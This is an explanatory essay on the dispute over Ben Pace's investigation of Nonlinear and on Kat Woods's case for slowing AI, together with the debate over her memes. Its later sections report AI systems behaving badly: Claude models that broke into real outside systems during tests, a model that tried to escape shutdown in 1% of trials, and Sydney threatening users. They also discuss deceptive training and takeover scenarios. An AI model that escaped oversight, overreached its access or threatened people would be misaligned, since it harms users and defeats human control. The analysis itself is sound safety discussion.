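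A commenter under Pace's post answered Nonlinear's defence with an example. Suppose Alice wrongly believed that malaria nets were useless, and someone threatened to reveal damaging secrets about her unless she stopped saying so. The threat would be wrong even though the person making it was right about the nets and had nothing personal to gain. If so, Woods's message was a mistake even if everything Alice had said about Nonlinear was false. Another, more sympathetic commenter read the message as a response to Alice's own threat to Nonlinear's reputation, and blamed a badly designed living arrangement more than anyone's character.

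### Whether the inquiry was fair

Pace spent 100 to 200 hours on the inquiry over six months and interviewed 10 to 15 people. He told readers at the start that he had gone looking for negative information and that they should allow for it. The warning was honest, but it is hard for readers to make that allowance because they can't know what he would have found if he had looked for positive information as well.

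Nonlinear stressed that only two of its 21 workers had complained. But most of the 21 worked remotely, and by Pace's count the two who complained, Alice and Chloe, were the only employees who lived with the founders. Nonlinear also said that Pace was wrong to call Alice the only person it had incubated. It said there were six others, all with positive things to say, and that he had spoken to none of them. Pace does seem to have been mistaken, since Nonlinear had announced in 2022 that it was incubating three people to run a hiring agency.

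He also paid each of them $5,000 of his own money. He disclosed the payments in the post and described them as compensation for their courage and the dozens of hours they had spent helping him. Nonlinear objected that he had committed to paying before he saw its evidence, and that this would make it harder for him to change his mind. The payments probably did not prompt the allegations, since by Nonlinear's account the two had been making them for more than a year.

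The founders had one three-hour call with Pace, about 60 hours before he published. Spartz said they had expected it to be the first of many. When Pace sent a written summary of their side, Spartz replied "Good summary!" and added that some points still needed clarification, but Pace quoted only the first part. Woods said they received the draft post less than a day before publication, while they were travelling, and that it contained at least 14 allegations Pace hadn't raised on the call. They asked for a week to assemble their evidence and threatened to sue Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, for libel if the post went up sooner, but Pace published it without waiting.

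Pace's post says he shared what he had because people thinking of working for Nonlinear needed to know, and because he believed Nonlinear had tried to suppress the information and so preferred to err on the side of publishing. Woods quoted him as telling the founders that he wasn't "beholden" to give them time to prepare. One of his defenders, answering Spartz in the comments under Woods's first reply, guessed that three hours had been enough for the founders to say what they disputed and outline their proof, and that Pace had heard nothing likely to change his conclusion.

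Another week would have made the six-month inquiry about 4% longer and let Pace read the contract and the interview transcript before he wrote about pay. It probably wouldn't have changed his view of the messages to Alice, which he had already seen.

The pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains criticised the process at length on 19 December in *Effective Aspersions: How the Nonlinear Investigation Went Wrong*. Woods had made a similar point in her reply, which includes a parody of a hit piece, made up of anonymous complaints about Pace. She then tells readers that it is completely unfair to him and that she could do the same to anyone. Many readers seem to have had doubts about both sides. On the EA Forum, Pace's post has 432 points, *Effective Aspersions* has 346, and Nonlinear's reply has 151.

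### Corrections and later reviews

Pace made three small corrections within a week. He changed the post to say that Alice travelled with the group from November 2021 but started work around February, that the $10,000 was his own, not Lightcone's, and that Woods and Emerson Spartz, but not Drew, had intimidated the workers. On 15 September he announced that he had finished investigating, but he resumed after Nonlinear replied. In a comment on the forum's page *All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies*, he said he was checking the two or three claims that most contradicted his post and intended to publish the results. It is unclear whether he published them.

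On 3 January 2024 Rafael Harth shared on the forum *Practically A Book Review*, a long review from the blog Thing of Things. It reconstructs events mainly from Nonlinear's reply. This makes it a useful check on Pace's account, because anything unflattering to Nonlinear in that reply can't be the result of Pace's choice of sources.

Neither Pace's post nor Nonlinear's reply relies on a finding by a court or an independent investigator about how Nonlinear treated the two workers. Nonlinear said in December 2023 that it had decided not to sue, because it thought a lawsuit would make an AI catastrophe more likely. The organisers of EA Global, the movement's main conference series, wrote in 2023 that they had not let Woods or Emerson Spartz run any sessions since that February, and that they had been considering banning them from attending since May.

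Nonlinear called the accusations "almost entirely false, misleading, or catastrophizing normal things", but it admitted two faults. Spartz had snapped at Chloe on a stressful travel day and should have apologised at once, and Woods had gone three weeks without properly discussing work with Alice, which let a misunderstanding grow. Nonlinear also said that all its employees would now work remotely, that it would hire only assistants who had done the job before, and that it would not use the same pay arrangement again. Pace advised anyone considering a job with the founders to get a legal contract and a salary paid into their own bank account.

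## Woods's case for slowing AI, and the argument over memes

Woods set out the case for slowing AI in Clearer Thinking's *Concrete actions anyone can take to help improve AI safety* (2024), a podcast episode released on 4 July, nearly seven months after Nonlinear's long reply to the two workers. The host, Spencer Greenberg, had been one of Nonlinear's original advisers. He was sympathetic but raised most of the common objections.

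### Why slow down

Woods wanted people to build very powerful AI, but only once they knew how to do so safely. She thought they might build AI powerful enough to be dangerous before then, possibly "any year now".

Woods first argued that an AI could be dangerous without having superhuman intelligence. Her phrase "minimum viable x-risk" means an AI just capable enough to kill everyone. Such an AI might have to be far cleverer than any person, or it might only need to be as clever as Einstein, if a dictator could run a billion copies that worked together. By her definition, nuclear weapons are already an x-risk, because they could kill everyone even though they haven't. Woods wished nobody had developed them.

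Greenberg asked why an AI would want to kill everyone. Woods thought the most likely reason was indifference. People are wiping out other species without hating them, mostly because they want the land, and hardly anyone would cancel a building project to save an ant colony. Greenberg generalized that anyone who pursues one goal extremely hard tends to sacrifice everything else. Woods agreed and added that people would like only a few of the almost endless possible goals.

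The comparison with animals is good evidence that a powerful species can do enormous harm without malice. The point about endless goals is weaker, because developers train an AI towards goals they like rather than picking its goals at random. A lot therefore depends on whether the training works and whether anyone can tell.

Woods said that nobody can yet tell whether an AI shares our values. Evolution shaped people to have children, and for a long time they seemed to be following that goal, until they invented birth control. An AI could likewise appear to share our values during training and act on different ones later. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside AI systems, hope eventually to detect this, but Woods thought they were nowhere near doing so.

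She therefore wanted governments to treat AI like a new medicine, which a company must prove safe before selling. Regulators know how to run a drug trial, but according to Woods, nobody has a test that would prove a very capable AI safe. Until someone invents one, her rule would effectively ban systems above the dangerous level.

### Greenberg's doubts about the danger

Woods's examples of how AI might kill everyone included self-replicating nanotechnology and poison in every water supply. Greenberg said this could sound like magic. Poisoning all the world's water would be extremely hard for a person, and nobody knows what an AI would need in order to do it. Woods had already said that no single scenario was very likely. She compared the situation to playing chess against a grandmaster, where you can't predict the moves but you know you will lose.

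That comparison assumes an opponent far better than you, but "minimum viable x-risk" was supposed to cover weaker systems too, and for those someone has to describe a plan that could work. When Greenberg pressed for one, Woods suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war by hacking an arsenal, faking warnings of an attack or hiring people to cause provocations, and then take over from the survivors. Greenberg found the hacking plausible, because detailed knowledge helps with hacking and AI systems have trained on manuals that no human bothers to read. The takeover is harder to believe, because a nuclear war would also wreck power stations and chip factories. Woods said AI would be fine without sunlight or plants, but she didn't explain how it would manage without electricity or new chips.

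Woods's remarks about what AI could do are now badly out of date. In 2024 she put AI at about the 50th percentile of humans for dealing with new problems, and thought it might still have trouble with tic-tac-toe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) notes that by March 2026 AI was good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had expected, and was contributing new results to theoretical physics.

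The hacking has real precedents too. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A forum post, *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, identifies another incident, a hack involving the AI platform Hugging Face, as the one that ended researchers' optimism. These incidents make Greenberg's part of the scenario much more credible, though a company's network is probably far easier to enter than a nuclear arsenal.

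Greenberg also pointed out that companies already train AI to be helpful, using human ratings and written principles, and asked why it would end up indifferent. Woods answered that the training often failed even on systems less clever than their builders. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had threatened users, and its developers had struggled to stop it. She added that an AI that did obey its users could still help a dictator or a terrorist. Greenberg wasn't sure what it would mean for such a system to "truly" care about something.

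The Claude incidents are more relevant to the deeper worry than Sydney, because everyone could see that something had gone wrong with Sydney. Anthropic concluded that the Claude models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. The models had been through the kind of training Greenberg described, and their behaviour looks more like the indifference Woods described than like a hidden plan.

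### How a slowdown might work

Woods left the details to policymakers and technical experts, but mentioned two ideas. Governments could limit the computing power used to train the most advanced models, for example to no more than ChatGPT had needed. They could also require a remote off switch in the specialised chips, to use against anyone who broke the rules. Both ideas depend on big training projects being easy to spot. Woods noted that training a leading model took months and many millions of dollars, and said the chips all came through one company.

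A limit set at ChatGPT's level would have held AI close to where it was in 2024. Companies have since far exceeded that level, so a new model that complied would be a large step backwards. A fixed limit also becomes less effective as researchers find ways to get more out of the same computing power.

Woods thought almost any regulation would help because regulation usually slows technology down, which is why she normally dislikes it. But delay makes people safer only if researchers use the time to learn how to control AI. Woods was confident that they would eventually succeed, though she gave no estimate of how long it would take.

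Woods cited human cloning, nuclear weapons and biological weapons as precedents for slowing AI. Scientists could have been cloning people for decades, she said, but society decided against it. Most countries that want nuclear weapons still don't have them, and armies have rarely used biological weapons. Woods expected AI to be easier to hold back than nuclear weapons. North Korea could copy a weapon that others had invented, but if the leading countries paused AI development, North Korea would have to invent dangerous AI itself, and she doubted it could.

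Cloning is the closest match, because people stopped before doing it, but nobody stood to make nearly as much money from it as from AI. The nuclear example is about slowing the spread of a weapon after its invention, while Woods wanted to prevent the invention. Her argument about North Korea hardly applies to the United States or China, which wouldn't need to copy anyone.

Greenberg asked whether developers would simply move to a country without a pause. Woods expected "a bit of a whack-a-mole thing", starting with whoever was closest to building something deadly. She said American companies justify racing by pointing to China, and the Chinese government does the same by pointing to America, so each might stop if the other did. Greenberg replied that wanting others not to get ahead isn't the same as wanting everyone to stop. Woods conceded that company leaders might just be saying the right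 thing, and that it would be hard to persuade someone who thinks he is winning, but she would still push them to follow through. She said companies could keep making money by building products with the AI they already had.

She thought a pause would spread once one country had started it. After Britain abolished slavery, it pressed other countries to do the same, partly on moral grounds and partly so that they wouldn't keep an advantage Britain had given up. A country that had paused AI would have the same motives. This is a good reason to expect other countries to follow, but it gives little reason to expect the first country to pause, since that country has to accept the disadvantage before it has any reason to impose it on others.

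Slowing AI has since gained better-known supporters. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a July essay by six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose group had written the widely read scenario AI 2027. They want superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" to develop rather than a single year. Kokotajlo gave much the same reason as Woods, that society needs time to prepare and to solve the problems. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* described a pause or slowdown as "pretty likely" after the year's incidents. Its author had supported a pause but became more wary of it after talking to a contributor at the research group Anima Labs.

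### Outcomes worse than extinction

Woods most feared an AI that almost shared our values. Suppose Meta built a superintelligence whose only goal was to get people to click on Facebook ads. It would need people alive, so it might keep them in something like a factory farm, clicking forever. An AI with no use for people would merely kill them. Woods likewise thought it was better to be an ant than a pig, because people destroy ants that get in the way but want something from pigs that requires keeping them alive and miserable.

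If she is right, making an AI's values slightly better could make the outcome much worse, which is another reason to wait until the methods work well. But when Greenberg mentioned permanent dictatorship as an existential risk earlier in the interview, Woods was less worried about it than about extinction, because "it's really hard to get anything permanent" except death. That fits badly with the ad farm scenario, since the farm would also have to last a very long time to be worse than extinction. A superintelligence might be better than a dictator at making things last, though Woods didn't make that argument.

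Even if an AI were fully obedient, the question of whose values it should have would remain. Woods described a colleague in AI safety who would be happy to get any one person's values into an AI, and who then reassured her that animals don't matter. She would have considered his utopia a dystopia. She also recommended *Friendship is Optimal*, a story in which a superintelligence makes everyone happy but turns them into ponies. Woods found that outcome very weird but probably better than the present.

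### What Woods asked people to do

Woods spent the last part of the interview on what ordinary listeners could do. She suggested giving money to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, or to safety projects through the Nonlinear Network, which she was still running. She also suggested volunteering through PauseAI's online community, which she said had about 75 projects that needed help. Another option was to write to or phone political representatives, which she said might take three minutes. People in politics had told her that few voters call.

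She also defended "slacktivism", low-effort activism such as liking and sharing posts or adding a pause symbol to a profile name. Woods believed that most people already wanted AI to slow down but that politicians and companies didn't know it. She compared this to the emperor's new clothes, where everybody can see the truth and somebody has to say it loudly. She couldn't remember the exact polling figures, but in a 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That is strong support for making the risk a priority, which is easier to agree to than a pause.

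Woods gave a second reason that helps explain the memes. When she worked on global poverty, she could show people pictures of hungry children. The danger from AI is abstract, and she thought people weren't taking it seriously enough partly because it doesn't trigger their instincts.

### The posts and their critics

Woods posts on Reddit, Twitter, the EA Forum and LessWrong. Many of the Reddit posts are memes that answer common reasons for dismissing AI risk. Woods has written that Nonlinear aims its outreach at people who work in machine learning, and that other groups aim at the general public.

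Her short arguments often use a single striking number. In one LessWrong comment, she discussed tests in which an AI with a goal discovered that it was about to be shut down. One model tried to escape 1% of the time without any special prompting, and Woods pointed out that 1% of the millions of times people run it each day would be a lot. The total depends almost entirely on how many runs resemble the test. A million runs would produce 10,000 attempts if all of them did, but only 10 if one in a thousand did. Woods expected such situations to be fairly common, because an assistant that reads a user's email could learn that the user plans to replace it.

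Woods has written little about AI on LessWrong lately. She published seven posts there between June and September 2025, under the username KatWoods. One was about starting a for-profit AI safety organisation, another was about doing research with ChatGPT, and most of the others were about food, alcohol and having children. The most popular, with 301 points, argued that people should eat meat even if they hate factory farming.

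There is little evidence that Woods organised events, campaigns or online communities of her own in 2025 or 2026. In the 2024 interview she directed would-be volunteers to PauseAI. Others have organised around the same kind of content. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* describes a month-long bootcamp for influencers, where AI safety experts and internet celebrities visited people learning to make short videos. The article calls it an experiment in seeing what sticks.

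The best-known complaint about Woods's posts was the LessWrong post *Everywhere I Look, I See Kat Woods*. The pseudonymous user just_browsing agreed that AI safety was pressing and usually agreed with the facts behind the memes, but found the memes unfunny and thought they tried to convince readers without making them smarter. One recent meme gave the impression that every objection to AI risk was easy to debunk and that only a stupid person would remain unconvinced. To just_browsing, it conveyed none of the difficulty and uncertainty that thoughtful people still find in these questions after years of study.

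The author also complained that several subreddits had become more alike, partly because of prolific users such as Woods, and argued that the high scores of her posts didn't prove they were welcome, because people who disliked them might have left. Finally, the author compared her memes to those of the animal rights group PETA, which many people find embarrassing, and said that bad enough memes might likewise stop people taking AI safety seriously.

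Another user, seed, did find the memes funny, and accused just_browsing of holding Reddit to LessWrong's rules. Seed argued that LessWrong asks its members to explain rather than persuade because it exists to make people more rational. AI safety exists to stop people deploying dangerous AI, and outside LessWrong persuasion is a normal way to pursue a goal. Seed saw nothing wrong with appealing to feelings unless it led people to believe something false, and considered many of the memes valid rebuttals of bad arguments. On PETA, seed quoted the group's own list of victories, which included getting McDonald's to improve the welfare of farmed animals after more than 400 demonstrations.

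Seed is right that an advocate doesn't have to follow a discussion forum's rules. But the complaint about uncertainty still holds, because a meme that makes a hard question look easy misleads people by seed's own standard. Woods has shown that a short piece can avoid this. Her most popular LessWrong post on AI risk in recent years, *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, centers on uncertainty. The PETA comparison doesn't help either side much. Just_browsing admitted to not knowing whether PETA had done more good than harm, and the victories seed quoted came mainly from protests, undercover investigations, lawsuits and negotiations, so they are evidence for confronting companies rather than posting memes.

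### Whether this kind of outreach persuades people

Both users wanted to know whether such content changes minds. Two studies from 2026 come close to the question, though neither tested memes.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read a packet of articles. Most of the packets were neutral, and describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to readers' views. But 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet, with excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views changed substantially in a single session, so an explicit warning can work quickly. However, the researchers paid people to read and dropped anyone who failed a comprehension test, while a Reddit user may look at a meme for a few seconds. They also measured views immediately afterwards, so the change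 might not have lasted.

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The event lasted about an hour and included a conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The median overstates the change because the survey offered only seven ranges to choose from. The average rose by only about 6 percentage points, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

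The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were only two people. Even so, it makes sense that newcomers would change their estimates most, since they hadn't heard the arguments. People who work in machine learning or follow AI subreddits have probably heard them many times, so Woods might change more minds by posting elsewhere.

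She may not need to change them if her theory about the emperor's clothes is right, because the memes would then have to get people who already agree to speak up. Neither study measured whether anyone phoned a politician, donated or shared a post afterwards. They also didn't measure whether people thought less of AI safety campaigners, which was just_browsing's worry.
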